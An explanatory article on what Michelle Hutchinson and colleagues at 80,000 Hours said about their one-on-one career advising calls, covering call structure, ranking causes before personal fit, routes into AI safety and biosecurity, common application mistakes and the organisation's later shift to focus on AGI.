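# Michelle Hutchinson on what 80,000 Hours learned from its career advice calls

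## The interviews and how an advising call works

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives people free advice on using their careers to do good. Its name refers to the rough number of working hours in a career. It is part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways to help others. In a review of its work in 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours (2023) listed four programmes: a website, a job board, a podcast and a one-on-one service. The one-on-one service offers advising calls, in which an advisor and a selected applicant, the advisee, talk for 30 to 60 minutes.

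Michelle Hutchinson led the advising for several years and discussed it twice on the organisation's own podcast. Hutchinson, Wiblin and colleagues (2020) recorded the first conversation, *Michelle Hutchinson on what people most often ask 80,000 Hours*, in late 2019 and released it on 28 April 2020 as episode 75. Rob Wiblin, then director of research, hosted it with Arden Koehler from the research team. For the follow-up, Wiblin interviewed Hutchinson and Habiba Islam, a former barrister and management consultant who had since joined as an advisor. 80,000 Hours released this interview in two parts in March 2022, the first on the 9th. The conversation dates from late 2021, since Hutchinson said a new advisor, Matt Reardon, was about to join, and 80,000 Hours' *Our advisors want to talk with more people than ever before* (2022) lists him among the hires of 2021. Everyone in both recordings worked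 for 80,000 Hours, so these are insiders' accounts, though fairly candid ones.

Hutchinson wrote an Oxford doctorate in moral philosophy on global priorities research, the academic study of where effort to improve the world does the most good. While finishing it, she set up the operations of the Centre for Effective Altruism and became executive director of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. She then helped set up Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and ran its research operations. Careers advice did not seem like the natural next step, and she thought of herself as shy, but the 80,000 Hours team convinced her that anyone advising on its priority paths, the types of career it lists as among the most valuable it knows of, needs some experience of working in them. She ended up enjoying the job more than any previous one.

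### From application form to next steps

Applicants first fill in a form about their possible plans and the problems they think are most pressing. If the advisors accept them, they then fill in a preparation document. In 2019, it covered what people thought they were naturally best at and their key uncertainties. By the time of the follow-up, advisees also had to define "positive impact" and give some thoughts on how they would rank the world's problems, as Islam explained in the first part of the 80,000 Hours recording.

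The paperwork exists because the calls are short. Wiblin, who used to do advising, remembered spending much of a call collecting facts about the person and still not knowing enough at the end to recommend anything with confidence. Hutchinson thought the preparation document helped a great deal, although some people only discover during the call what they wanted to discuss.

Advisees fairly regularly told Hutchinson that writing the answers was useful in itself. 80,000 Hours later described the document as one of the parts of advising that people value most, and added that an hour spent on the questions can bring a lot of clarity even without an advisor. In 2019 Hutchinson was also wondering whether to add a line for Plan Z, the fallback a person knows they can rely on if everything else fails. She gave the example of moving back in with one's parents and getting a job in the local library.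 She thought everyone should have a Plan Z, though a call would seldom need to cover it.

Advisors book half an hour for a call but keep the full hour free. Hutchinson starts by discussing which problems the advisee thinks are the world's most pressing and what they want their career to achieve. She puts cause prioritisation (comparing problems to decide which is most worth working on) first because she thinks the choice can change a person's impact by orders of magnitude. Islam asks permission before discussing it, since some people arrive expecting to talk about jobs.

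The call then turns to the advisee's options, which are particular jobs for someone close to a decision but may be only broad directions for a student. Hutchinson wants people to rank the options by how much good each could do, and only then to consider personal fit, meaning how well a given person is likely to do in a given job. The advisor and advisee identify the key uncertainties, which are the unknowns that make it hard to choose between the leading options, and work out what the advisee can do to resolve them. In the second part of the 80,000 Hours follow-up, Hutchinson said that roughly the first two thirds of a call are spent learning about the person, and that next steps come towards the end. Someone with a very wide range of options may get only a couple of minutes on each.

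A call usually produces a ranked list on which the top two or three options stand out, with a way to test each. If one option is clearly ahead, the test may be to apply for ten jobs of that kind. Someone at an earlier stage, who had never thought of working in a particular field, might plan to read an article on why the problem matters, then another on what jobs exist in the field, and then talk to somebody who works there. If the field loses its appeal along the way, they move to the next one on the list.

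How directive a call feels depends on the advisor. Hutchinson tends to offer many considerations and few verdicts, which she attributed to her philosophy training. Some people find this helpful and others find it annoying. She thought other advisors have firmer opinions about what the person should do. She found polite advisees the hardest to read, because they would happily go along with a discussion of their values and then write on the feedback form that they would have liked to move on sooner.

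### Who gets a call

When Hutchinson recorded the first interview, the team had two advisors and could speak to between one in ten and one in five applicants. Even successful applicants often had to wait, which Hutchinson called a big problem because career decisions tend to have deadlines.

She and her colleague looked first for people who broadly shared the organisation's view of which problems are most pressing. 80,000 Hours had done most of its research on those problems and knew of few jobs outside them. It gives high priority to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. This emphasis owes much to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. By September 2023 the organisation ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem, as the advisor Abigail Hoskin wrote when her team took questions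 online. The field of AI safety covers research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems.

The calls were also more useful to people with few contacts in effective altruism. Someone who had read much of the website but knew nobody could learn about organisations and get introductions, while a well-connected person would hear little that was new. Being able to move helped too, because the advisors' networks were concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington DC and the London–Oxford area. Hutchinson warned that even someone in Los Angeles might get only general advice.

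Applicants could also be turned down because they were already well prepared. Someone who was choosing between three good options and knew how to get into any of them was a low priority for a call. Wiblin had seen rejected applications from people he described as "ludicrously capable". To save time, the team usually told such applicants only that advising would be less useful for them, so they generally didn't learn that they had been turned down for having an excellent plan. Two years later, in the 80,000 Hours follow-up, Hutchinson said she was particularly worried that people read a rejection as a strong negative judgement on their chances of doing good. The reason could be as accidental as whether an advisor happened to know someone with a similar project. By then, the team had begun introducing some of the people it turned down to others who could have this kind of conversation with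 them.

Other suitable people never applied. Before Hutchinson's time, 80,000 Hours had interviewed some who knew about the service and seemed like good candidates. Her impression of the results was that some thought, mostly wrongly, that advising was only for more impressive people, and that others realized on reflection that they had no good reason for not applying.

This filtering limits how far her observations apply. The mistakes she describes as common are those of people who had found 80,000 Hours, mostly agreed with its priorities, had the confidence to apply, and were still unsure enough of their plans for an hour-long call to be worthwhile.

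### What a call adds to the website

Much of the advice is free to read, so the calls have to offer something an article cannot. Hutchinson's basic answer in 2019 was that different people need to hear different things. Some underrate and others overrate themselves, but a general article gives both the same advice. She mentioned an advisee from Germany who knew what jobs they could get there but had no idea how the same background would be valued in Britain or the United States.

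By the follow-up, she had sorted the value of a call into three kinds. First, an advisor can act as a sounding board, helping the person rank options and plan next steps. Second, an advisor can encourage them, either by confirming that a plan is sensible or by pushing them to contact people they would not have dared to write to. Third, an advisor can offer introductions to people in a field and pointers to specific resources, which she thinks probably provide most of the value.

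The sounding board is the easiest of these to replace. Hutchinson conceded in the Hutchinson and colleagues interview that a friend could often question a plan as well as she could, and would know the person better. An advisor also has a reasonable overview of the available roles and a lot of practice at finding the decision that matters. Islam added in the 80,000 Hours follow-up that it is socially awkward to ask a friend to talk about nothing but you for an hour.

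80,000 Hours hopes that a call will lead to a "plan change", its term for a change of career direction that it attributes at least partly to its own work. It would like to know the advice's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. To compare very different careers, it uses a unit called the discounted impact-adjusted peak year (DIPY). One DIPY is a year of important, high-quality work at a person's peak output, and the staff set the scale so that it roughly equals a year of their own work.

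Hutchinson said the biggest gap between what advisees hope for and what they get is being told what to do. The gap is widest among talented young people, who have so many options that they would love somebody to narrow them down. She sympathised, because before she joined she had half expected her new colleagues to give her the answers. Advisors started sending people the 2020 episode before a call, partly to lower such expectations. They also can't meet some other requests, such as for a list of openings in a niche the organisation has never studied.

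Wiblin tested this modesty in the second part of the 80,000 Hours follow-up by bringing up "Against Advice", an essay by the philosopher Agnes Callard. As he summarized it, Callard separates instructions, which work for anyone, from coaching, which depends on knowing a person well, and argues that advice fails because it is meant to do what coaching does but is as brief as instructions. Wiblin thought the calls were close enough to coaching for this criticism not to apply. Hutchinson was less sure that advisors know people well enough to tailor much, and preferred to call the work signposting, in which someone asks where to find a thing and the advisor points them to it. She then partly took this back, because an advisor who has read a young person's CV can say something about which roles are realistic. Her first answer seems to better describe what an advisor can do in 30 to 60 minutes.

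### From case studies to a thousand people a year

At first, staff researched a person's situation, talked with them for several hours, did more research and came back with an answer. They called this the "case study model" because they wrote up many of the cases for other readers. It made sense while 80,000 Hours had little general research to offer, since at least one person was sure to use the work. As its written advice grew, the team moved to a call of about an hour that advisors could repeat with many people.

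Hutchinson reconsidered the format in 2020. One alternative was to spend about 20 hours on each person, with a call every month or so. She thought the later hours would add less than the first, because an advisor can share much of their advice quickly. She also thought long-term guidance was better coming from a mentor who knows the person. Other options she considered were 15-minute calls, workshops and speaking tours.

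80,000 Hours deliberately expanded its advising slowly at first. Hutchinson was the only advisor at the start of 2019. New people put a strain on a small team, and she did not think 80,000 Hours yet knew which part of a call mattered most, which made it hard to say whom to hire. The pace then picked up. By Islam's figures, the organisation had advised a little over 800 people in its entire history when it surveyed its users in 2020. In January 2022, 80,000 Hours reported that it had held more than 800 calls in 2021 alone and spoken to about half of all applicants. By March 2022 it was advising around 1,000 people a year, and in August 2024 Hutchinson put the figure at about 1,500 in a post on introductions for 80,000 Hours.

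In the team's 2023 question session with Hoskin, one advisor estimated that each advisee takes 2.25 hours of work, including the hour-long call, preparation, notes, introductions and emails. The advisor also estimated that a full-time advisor does about 400 calls a year.

### The service in 2026

Hutchinson no longer runs it. She moved to podcast strategy in 2025, and on her profile page she now describes herself as head of the Studio team, which produces the show. An advising manager leads the advisors, who each hold 10 to 12 conversations a week, according to *Open position*, an 80,000 Hours job advertisement from May 2026.

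80,000 Hours still follows the steps she described: an application, preparation, a one-on-one video call and, in some cases, continued contact. The people it aims to advise have changed more. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, the organisation reported that it had narrowed its main focus to the arrival of artificial general intelligence. According to its current advising page, *Talk through what's happening in AI*, it gives priority to people who can make a big difference soon, which often means at least five years of work experience. Students can still apply, as can people already deeply involved in effective altruism, whom the advisors would often have passed over in 2019.

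Software now helps select applicants. Staff developed its criteria from more than 20,000 applications they reviewed by hand and more than 6,000 calls. When staff are highly confident that the software matches their own judgement, its decision can take effect without a human looking at the application, though applicants can ask for a second review. People who are turned down, or don't want to wait two to three weeks for a reply, can use an AI advisor that requires no application and recommends specific jobs from the job board.

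80,000 Hours says it has spoken with over 8,000 people. A year earlier, it reported in *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising* that it had "helped" over 5,000. The two totals probably count different things, since a rise of 3,000 in one year would be double the rate Hutchinson gave for 2024.

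## Choosing a problem before a job, and the route to AI safety

In Hutchinson's experience, most people choose a career by collecting options that do at least some good and picking the one that appeals to them most. Her rule is instead to rank options by impact before considering personal fit. She said in the Hutchinson and colleagues interview that the usual approach makes sense when the options are about equally good, as they often are in everyday life. She thinks careers are different because some jobs do hundreds of times more good than others.

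### How big the differences are

Jobs can differ this much even within a single cause. Hutchinson gave the example of AIDS, which she often used at Giving What We Can. Someone who wants to reduce its harm could treat late complications such as Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer, or hand out antiretroviral drugs or condoms. Some of these would help vastly more people than others, though she gave no figures.

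Hutchinson thought that moving to a badly neglected cause could multiply a person's impact by perhaps a hundred. She had in mind the risk of human extinction, which she believes gets too little research and money, partly because the work is speculative and partly because people have more incentive to deal with nearer problems. Advisees seldom disputed this, but they weren't used to thinking in such terms. They sorted problems into important and unimportant ones, then leaned towards an important one that was easy to start working on.

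In the 80,000 Hours follow-up, Islam illustrated the point with budgets. Climate change gets about a tenth as much money as US welfare, and preventing pandemics gets about a tenth as much as climate change. The spending gap suggests that one more person would make more difference on pandemics, but how much more depends on how bad the problem is and whether extra work can help. The hundredfold figure is also a rough judgement, and Hutchinson accepted that such things are extremely hard to quantify.

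An invented example shows how much depends on that figure. Suppose someone could do one unit of good a year in a job that suits them, and could do 100 in a job on a neglected problem if they were equally good at it. If they would be only a tenth as productive in the second job, they would do 10 units there. Now suppose they give the hundredfold claim a one-in-five chance of being right, and otherwise think the two problems equally important. The expected multiplier drops to about 21 (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 1), so they would expect to do about 2.1 units of good in the second job. That is still more than in the first, but there is a four-in-five chance that they would do only a tenth of the good they could have done. With a one-in-ten chance of the claim being right, the jobs are almost level, at 1.09 units to 1.

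In a later online Q&A, Hoskin's *We're the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team* (September 2023), the advisors wrote that differences in how well people fit a job are often larger than differences in how important problems are. If so, anyone who followed Hutchinson's order strictly would often end up in the wrong job. The order is easier to defend as a way to get people to consider the best options properly before dismissing them, and she did present it partly as a change of framing.

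### Finding out what people value

Advisees can't rank their options until they know what they are trying to achieve, and Hutchinson often found that their stated values didn't match their favourite cause. Her usual example was climate change. Some advisees said they cared mainly about people alive today, yet thought climate change was one of the most important problems. When she asked why, they turned out to be worried about people living long after the next 30 years, so they did care about the future. Noticing this brings an advisee closer to 80,000 Hours' view that existential risks should take priority.

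Some people worry about the climate for a different reason. Islam said that she cares about climate change partly because the poorest countries will probably suffer most from it and did almost nothing to cause it. Someone who shares that view can put climate change first without any special concern for the distant future. Islam thinks the same injustice applies to AI, since a textile worker in Bangladesh had no part in creating an AI system with harmful goals but might still suffer from it. This argument is separate from the one about the distant future, and an advisor has to find out which of the two a person holds.

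The advisors very rarely get into technical philosophy. Islam recommends *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's accessible book on existential risk, to people who want to form a view. Hutchinson said someone with strong intuitions on both sides might need years to reach a satisfying answer, so a call won't settle it. She was more concerned about people who think the question is beyond them. One woman with a Cambridge PhD in physics described herself to Hutchinson as not smart enough to judge which problems matter most.

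Facts can matter as much as values. People who worry about overpopulation are often surprised by how far fertility rates have fallen. The outcome can also surprise the advisor. Islam checked in with one advisee after a few months and found that they had taken up something like meditation in search of bliss.

### When the best option doesn't appeal

Advisees fairly often told Hutchinson that a problem was probably the best one for them to work on, then ruled it out because they didn't feel passionate about it. She considers this a mistake, because a lot of impact may be at stake and people are bad at predicting what they will enjoy. Passion also depends on what other people talk about. Her advisees heard about climate change all the time, but when she spoke in December 2019, few people around them discussed pandemics. She suggested that reading a book such as *Spillover*, about diseases that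 jump from animals to humans, might change how they felt.

Hutchinson suggests working out what keeps a particular person motivated and whether a job on the neglected problem could provide it, then having them try some of the work to find out. Some people need to see those they are helping, which would make it very hard for them to work on the far future. Hutchinson herself is mostly driven by not wanting to let her team down, so she can be happy working on many different things.

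Wiblin had heard of readers who came away from the website believing that it doesn't matter whether they find their work interesting, which he said was "absolutely not what we're saying". Hutchinson knew of a few people who had moved from the humanities to the sciences because they had heard that they ought to do computer science. She thought this was likely to burn out people who already know they do better at the humanities.

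She has had to apply the advice to herself. In February 2021 she published a blog post called "Why I find longtermism hard, and what keeps me motivated", which Wiblin asked her about in the 80,000 Hours follow-up. She found it outrageous that people die of malaria because they lack a cheap bed net, and nobody will be able to help them later. Letting them die in order to work on the far future felt "intolerably callous". That work is also more speculative, and if it prevents a catastrophe, the people who did it will probably never know.

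Wiblin asked whether such a strong feeling should make her doubt the philosophy. She said it probably should, at least enough to check the arguments more carefully. She had done that and found no good reason to value people less because they will live later. She also feels more for people in Britain than for people on the other side of the world, and regards both feelings as largely bias. This answers only the moral part of her worry, because someone can value future people equally and still doubt that anything done today will help them.

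Day to day, she relies mostly on having colleagues she cares about. When she has to do something particularly stressful, she rereads a note from one of them about how important it is to help those who can't help themselves. Islam's difficulty is slightly different. She feels drawn to helping the worst off, who may be the people alive now if life keeps improving.

### Roles that aren't on the list

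Hutchinson said it was "definitely not the case" that 80,000 Hours was only enthusiastic about its priority paths, though many people assumed so. The staff had looked for types of role that could absorb many people and still be among the most important. She thought that most of the very best roles probably either need only a few people or are ones 80,000 Hours hasn't discovered yet, which makes them hard to write an article about.

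By the time of the first interview, the website had a section on "niche paths" to correct the impression that, as Wiblin put it, "there's only 10 things that are good in the whole world". One of these paths was journalism, which is so hard to get into that Hutchinson wouldn't advise people to aim for it without evidence they would be good at it. She wanted advisees to look for roles that suited their own backgrounds and compare them just as carefully. One man she had spoken to left real estate finance to set up a shrimp welfare charity. The idea was his, and she had gone through his reasoning and told him it made sense.

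### How people moved into AI safety

One of Hutchinson's advisees was very good at mathematics and was considering studying economics to do global priorities research. He already knew about technical AI safety, but had been comparing the two by which felt more appealing. On the call, they discussed what the work would involve day to day. He loved pure mathematics, and economists in global priorities research do little that resembles it, so they concluded that he might do better to try technical AI safety first. Hutchinson didn't say what he did next.

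Another advisee liked their job at a tech company but expected to leave within the next couple of years. Hutchinson suggested applying to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The advisee applied immediately and got a job, so the call seems to have brought forward a departure the advisee already expected. Hutchinson didn't say whether the new job was in AI safety.

She told Jacob Hilton's story in more detail, but introduced him as an old friend who used to volunteer at Giving What We Can, not as an advisee. After university he went into quantitative trading to earn money to donate. A couple of years later, people whose judgement he trusted led him to think he might do more good working directly on AI safety, although he was sceptical at the time about how important the work was. He first asked his employer for a chance to learn some of the skills, and moved to a research desk where he could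 pick up machine learning. He then won a fellowship at OpenAI and stayed on in a job there. At each stage he could learn more about the work and his doubts before committing further.

Islam told the story of Neel, an advisee. After graduating, he did internships at DeepMind, at two academic centres where he explored AI safety, and at the trading firm Jane Street. He then joined the AI company Anthropic. The call she described was a follow-up about which internships to choose. He had already started writing out his reasoning and asking people he trusted for comments, and she called her contribution "debugging". He came away thinking he might have more flexibility than he had assumed, for instance over timing.

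Jonas, another advisee, was doing a PhD in law and already knew the philosopher Nick Bostrom's ideas about existential risk and AI. Islam and Hutchinson introduced him to people in effective altruism who were thinking about law. He became one of the main people running the Legal Priorities Project, which does legal research from a longtermist perspective, and at the time of the follow-up he was also doing a policy internship at DeepMind. Islam advises the project and disclosed this as a conflict of interest.

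At least three of these four advisees knew about AI safety before their calls. Sophie made the biggest change of direction described in the two interviews, moving into biosecurity, the effort to prevent pandemics and other biological disasters. When she spoke to Hutchinson, she was an undergraduate in human biology and ethics and was considering medicine or law. According to Islam, Sophie had always wanted to be a surgeon, and everyone around her expected it. After the call and a lot of reading about pandemics on the 80,000 Hours website, she looked for ways to contribute to biosecurity. She tried laboratory work and copywriting, then helped found 1Day Sooner, which campaigned during the COVID pandemic for trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. By the follow-up, she had moved abroad for a master's degree at the Center for Health Security. Hutchinson credited her with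 starting from the problem rather than from what she had already studied, while Islam thought a grant from the funder Open Philanthropy had also been pivotal.

Islam's more general advice to software engineers in 2022 was to consider machine learning research engineering, which means building and running experiments, within a safety team. Many new AI safety projects had started and needed good engineers, but interested engineers often thought they had to do a PhD and become researchers, which takes different skills.

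A year and a half later, the advisors were more cautious. Someone in the question session hosted by Hoskin had applied to at least five fellowships, some with about thirty applicants per place. The team agreed that a shortage of mentors and jobs made technical AI safety less valuable to try. They still thought it was often worth trying for people with the right fit, preferably through an ordinary academic or software engineering route, because the skills are also useful in policy and information security. One advisor admitted being too optimistic about people's chances of getting these jobs, and felt bad about it.

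### How hard to push

Some people with good corporate jobs came to Hutchinson hoping to hear that they should go into sustainability consulting. She would tell them that it sounded a bit better than a standard corporate job but that it would be hard to have much impact there, and ask whether they had considered something quite different. This could be a real disappointment, but one of them soon found another job that she thought would do much more good, and wrote to her that the advice was medicine he had needed but not wanted.

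Koehler suggested that difficult calls like this one probably have the biggest impact, since they change what people do. Hutchinson agreed, but worried about people who react differently. If someone expects help with their chosen cause and hears that another might be a hundred times more important, they may lose faith in 80,000 Hours and its approach to doing good. She found it very hard to know how frank to be.

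Advisors can also be wrong. Before she joined 80,000 Hours, Hutchinson advised a woman to learn more about the charity sector before starting her own charity. The woman started it anyway, with experienced mentors, and it went extremely well. That is a good reason for advisors to explain the comparison frankly and leave the decision to the advisee.

In the 2023 question session, someone had heard a complaint that the advisors "just tell everyone to go into AI safety", and asked for figures to refute it. The team had none because it didn't track what share of people it thought should enter the field. The advisors acknowledged that they were more likely to point people towards AI safety than away from it. But they would look at other options with someone who was burnt out or whose applications had been unsuccessful, and one advisor wouldn't usually press people who were happy with their progress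 elsewhere, so the complaint was probably exaggerated.

Another participant worried that advisees might feel pressured and keep quiet about it, because the advisors also suggest candidates to employers. The team's former line manager replied that colleagues review many recorded calls and that later surveys let people report harm anonymously. The harm people reported most often was feeling bad about being turned down for a call.

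### The move to a focus on AI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but kept publishing on many others. On 20 March 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) announced a narrower focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match humans across most intellectual work. The organisation would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and jobs in other fields would have to meet a higher standard to appear on its job board. The advisors had less to change, since they already prioritised people interested in AI risk. 80,000 Hours now describes its podcast as offering "the most important conversations about artificial intelligence".

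80,000 Hours still doesn't think that everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI, as it explains in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). It continues to advise on biosecurity where AI affects the risks, but has suggested that someone else could set up a careers service for the rest of that field.

The forecasts behind the advice have changed since 2022. In that year's follow-up, Islam said that people were often surprised by a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which gave a median date of 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. By March 2025, 80,000 Hours considered AGI by 2030 plausible. In 2026 it changed the wording to "within the next decade", and it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period a probability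 above one half. Transformative AI and AGI aren't quite the same thing, but a student who began a long course of training in 2022 could expect to finish well before 2050, while one who begins now might still be training when AGI arrives.

Some readers objected to the change. One commenter on 80,000 Hours' Effective Altruism Forum announcement argued that it should have created a separate organisation for AI, because newer projects couldn't quickly replace a trusted service covering many causes. The commenter added that even if AGI was close, the world would need people working on nuclear weapons and pandemics. A staff member replied that a separate website remained possible, but that the existing one didn't convey how urgent the staff thought AI was. The site's older material would still be there for people who disagreed.

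Another critic accused 80,000 Hours of treating the comparison of causes as finished. Koehler replied that people and organisations have always had to pick an intermediate goal on the way to doing good. That is true, but it fits poorly with Hutchinson's method, in which advisees compare the problems for themselves. They will have less information for that comparison if 80,000 Hours stops researching the alternatives.

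When Hutchinson and Islam told the stories above about AI careers, neither mentioned that working at an AI company can also do harm. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic build the kind of systems that people in AI safety worry about, and an employee may make those systems safer but may also help the company build them faster. In its statement on AGI, 80,000 Hours lists work at an AI company among the roles where people can do a lot of accidental harm, and says that they need to stay firmly focused on having a positive impact. In 2023 the advisors had similarly said that people who take a machine learning job to donate the salary shouldn't work for an actively harmful employer. Neither warning includes a way to tell which companies or teams are acceptable. Anyone using Hutchinson's ranking has to decide that before considering personal fit, because a person who is very good at a harmful job does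 more harm.

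## Common mistakes in applying, planning and taking risks

Many advisees who have ranked their options hold back from applying. In the Hutchinson and colleagues interview, Hutchinson said that quite a few of her advisees felt sure they couldn't get a competitive job, so they weren't going to try. Some may have known of the research showing that people tend to be overconfident, and people also hate being rejected. Encouragement takes up more of her calls than people expect, though she also talks to plenty of overconfident people.

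### Applying too narrowly

How people feel about rejection depends partly on their field. Someone with a new philosophy PhD applies for dozens of academic jobs and expects to be turned down for nearly all of them. People from other fields see how many others have applied and wonder why they should bother. Koehler had friends who kept a spreadsheet of their rejections and competed to collect the most.

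Hutchinson advises people to apply for both stretch jobs, which they may well not get, and safer ones, and to consider more kinds of employer. An advisee interested in biosecurity might know of the effective altruist organisations where their friends work but never have thought of Johns Hopkins. Wiblin said, without naming a study, that as he understood the research on decision-making, narrowing the options too early is one of the biggest mistakes people make, and people pushed to add options often end up choosing one of the new ones.

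Wiblin also thought that underconfidence usually does more harm than overconfidence. An overconfident person wastes some time on hopeless applications, while an underconfident one may miss out on a much better career by not putting in a few more weeks' work. Hutchinson agreed that this is typically true, except for people who apply for too few backup jobs and can run out of savings with no job and no idea what to do next. Koehler pointed out that both kinds of people should apply more widely, which is convenient because it is hard to tell which kind you are.

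Getting a job can take a lot of applications. In a clip from 80,000 Hours' compilation of past interviews, *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the organisation, says that a typical process might accept a couple of percent of applicants. He concludes that people need to apply to somewhere between 20 and more than 50 places to be confident of getting a job. That looks optimistic for an average applicant. If each application had an independent 2% chance of success, 50 applications would lead to at least one offer only 64% of the time, and it would take about 114 to reach 90%. With a 5% chance each, 50 applications would lead to at least one offer 92% of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, because the same weak CV goes to every employer. Todd's example was a strong candidate, his colleague Howie Lempel, who applied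 to about 30 places. Almost all of them turned him down before the Brookings Institution, a leading think tank, made him an offer.

In the first part of the 80,000 Hours follow-up, Islam described a case of underconfidence. A policy organisation was hiring for an operations strategy role, and Islam suggested several people to the hiring manager, who contacted some of them. One had already seen the advertisement and decided she wasn't qualified. When the manager told her that 80,000 Hours thought she would be a good fit, she applied and got the job. She had clearly misjudged her chances, but she also applied knowing that the employer was interested, which she couldn't have learned from an advisor's encouragement alone. Islam didn't say what happened to the others.

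Hutchinson gives the example of Michael, a law student in Australia who was applying rather cautiously. He had the impression that organisations focused on doing good receive huge numbers of applications. She urged him to apply for jobs that would be useful immediately, as well as those that would build his skills, and he became a researcher at Giving What We Can. Even narrowly missing out on a job can help, since employers may remember strong runners-up or recommend them to others in the field.

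Applying widely can lead people to settle for a backup that makes an early offer. Final-year students often start with good consulting firms, which recruit early at top universities and seem a reasonable baseline. Once they have an offer, they find it hard to turn down or to keep applying elsewhere. Hutchinson thinks some firms deliberately try to be the first to give an answer. She suggests deciding beforehand which applications are backups, then finding out which of the best options open early and which backups can wait, though this only works if the deadlines allow it.

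Wiblin recommended that people who dread applying for jobs practise on ones they don't want. Hutchinson thought this sounded like a great strategy, though neither mentioned that it would take up employers' time. She added that long, stressful application processes often reveal the most about what a job would be like.

### Planning only as far as the next job

Hutchinson often met people who had thought hard about their next job but very little about where it might lead. Her example was someone who finishes a PhD and joins the consulting firm McKinsey because it looks good on a CV. They will learn something there, but perhaps not what they need for any career they are considering, and the work leaves little room to think about what comes next. Islam, who spent four years in consulting, remembered having no headspace for such questions and suggested that people in these jobs take some leave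 to think. Wiblin asked whether anyone had the opposite problem of an incredibly elaborate plan, and Hutchinson couldn't think of a case.

A related mistake is ruling out work because of a stereotype. Advisees frequently dismissed quantitative trading because they weren't the "confident bro" type, though some hedge funds are full of quiet mathematicians. Others felt tied to their degree. In the second part of the 80,000 Hours follow-up, Hutchinson described medical students who have doubts after two years but finish the course to avoid wasting it. They then do two more years of hospital training to keep the option of being a doctor, and only then leave. Two qualified doctors were working on 80,000 Hours' internal systems at the time.

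Her remedy is to apply the steps of an advising call to long-term options: shortlist the best, name the key uncertainties and find the quickest way to test each one. Islam calls a series of such tests, each slightly longer than the last, a "ladder of cheap tests". 80,000 Hours also recommends having a Plan A, a Plan B and a Plan Z.

Hutchinson mentioned talking to doctors who were considering public health and had not thought of biosecurity. Suppose one of these doctors (the details are invented) shortlists clinical work in a poor country, public health and biosecurity. The doctor thinks biosecurity would do the most good but knows the least about it. Her main uncertainties are whether she would miss seeing patients and whether anyone would hire her without laboratory experience. She could spend an evening reading about the jobs, then half an hour talking to a doctor who has made the move.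 If the conversation discourages her, she can move on to public health, having lost only that time. If biosecurity still looks promising, she could use a week's leave to write a short policy paper and see how she likes desk work. After that she could apply for several biosecurity posts, with some public health jobs as backups. Her Plan Z might be temporary hospital shifts.

Hutchinson would usually leave applications until late in this sequence, because reading a couple of articles is much quicker than applying. Koehler similarly said in a clip in the 2025 compilation, citing Douglas Hubbard's *How to Measure Anything*, that the less someone knows about a field, the more they can learn from half an hour with a person who works in it.

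The test that takes the least time and effort shouldn't always come first, though. Ollie, who was advised by one of Hutchinson's colleagues, was doing a PhD in biotechnology and couldn't decide between academia and policy. Academics tend to look unfavourably on people who leave for a couple of years and come back, so he considered doing a postdoc first and trying policy afterwards. Such tests can also mislead. Hutchinson had watched several friends do advising and still failed to predict how much she would enjoy it.

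Some people find career planning daunting. Hutchinson barely had a career plan until she worked through the organisation's planning process with Koehler, and she said that taking herself seriously enough to do it felt almost like bragging. The process led her to apply to help make grants at the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund. Islam warned against trying to map out every year. She thought a plan should have a general direction and some practical next steps, and leave room to change.

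Some people at 80,000 Hours and on its podcast don't share Hutchinson's doubts about respectable first jobs. In the same compilation, Alex Lawsen, who joined the advising team after Islam, says that people undervalue normal jobs at well-run organisations, where established programmes train graduates well. Lawsen cites the trading firm Jane Street, but notes that it also selects very talented people. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggests that people early in their careers choose a skill to become really good at, since they may well change causes later. Hutchinson's criticism still applies to the PhD graduate who can't say what they want to learn at McKinsey, but it is less convincing for a 22-year-old who still needs to build basic skills.

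### Writing to strangers

Many of these tests depend on talking to someone who does the job, and Hutchinson thinks people ask for this kind of help too rarely. She recommends sending a very short email with a CV attached. One line should explain why the sender chose this person, and another should make a fairly small request. A student who wants to be a research assistant might write to a professor, name two papers they liked and list the skills they could offer.

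Her evidence comes from her own experience. When she was setting up the Centre for Effective Altruism, she asked people who had founded charities how to deal with the British registration authorities, and was surprised by how helpful the founders were. Later, at the Global Priorities Institute, she had to write a grant application on virtue ethics, a branch of moral philosophy she knew little about. She sent it to the world's top few specialists, and recalled that two out of three agreed to look it over. Wiblin said he answers most of the career questions he gets, especially the short, clear ones. When he doesn't reply, he has usually just forgotten, and he couldn't recall ever resenting anyone for asking.

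These examples are weak evidence of how often such emails work. Hutchinson was writing from an Oxford institute with a specific document to discuss, and a student with neither might do worse. 80,000 Hours reused her advice in its April 2025 compilation, which also has a clip of the machine learning researcher Chris Olah setting a higher standard. Olah considers 99% of the cold emails he receives terrible, and says that even a polite request for a half-hour call about getting into machine learning is unlikely to get an answer. He spent a week on some of his most important emails. Many were only a few paragraphs long, but he had read five of the recipient's papers first. He also suggests writing to somebody less famous. A quick note like Hutchinson's is probably enough for a person who rarely gets such requests, but writing to a well-known researcher may take Olah's level of preparation.

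### Comparison and overwork

Hutchinson found that people who try hard to do good tend to compare themselves with the most impressive person they can find. She did this herself at the Global Priorities Institute, where she kept wishing she were her manager, the philosopher Hilary Greaves. She couldn't always distinguish what she could do by trying harder from what she could do only by being a different person, and this made her anxious.

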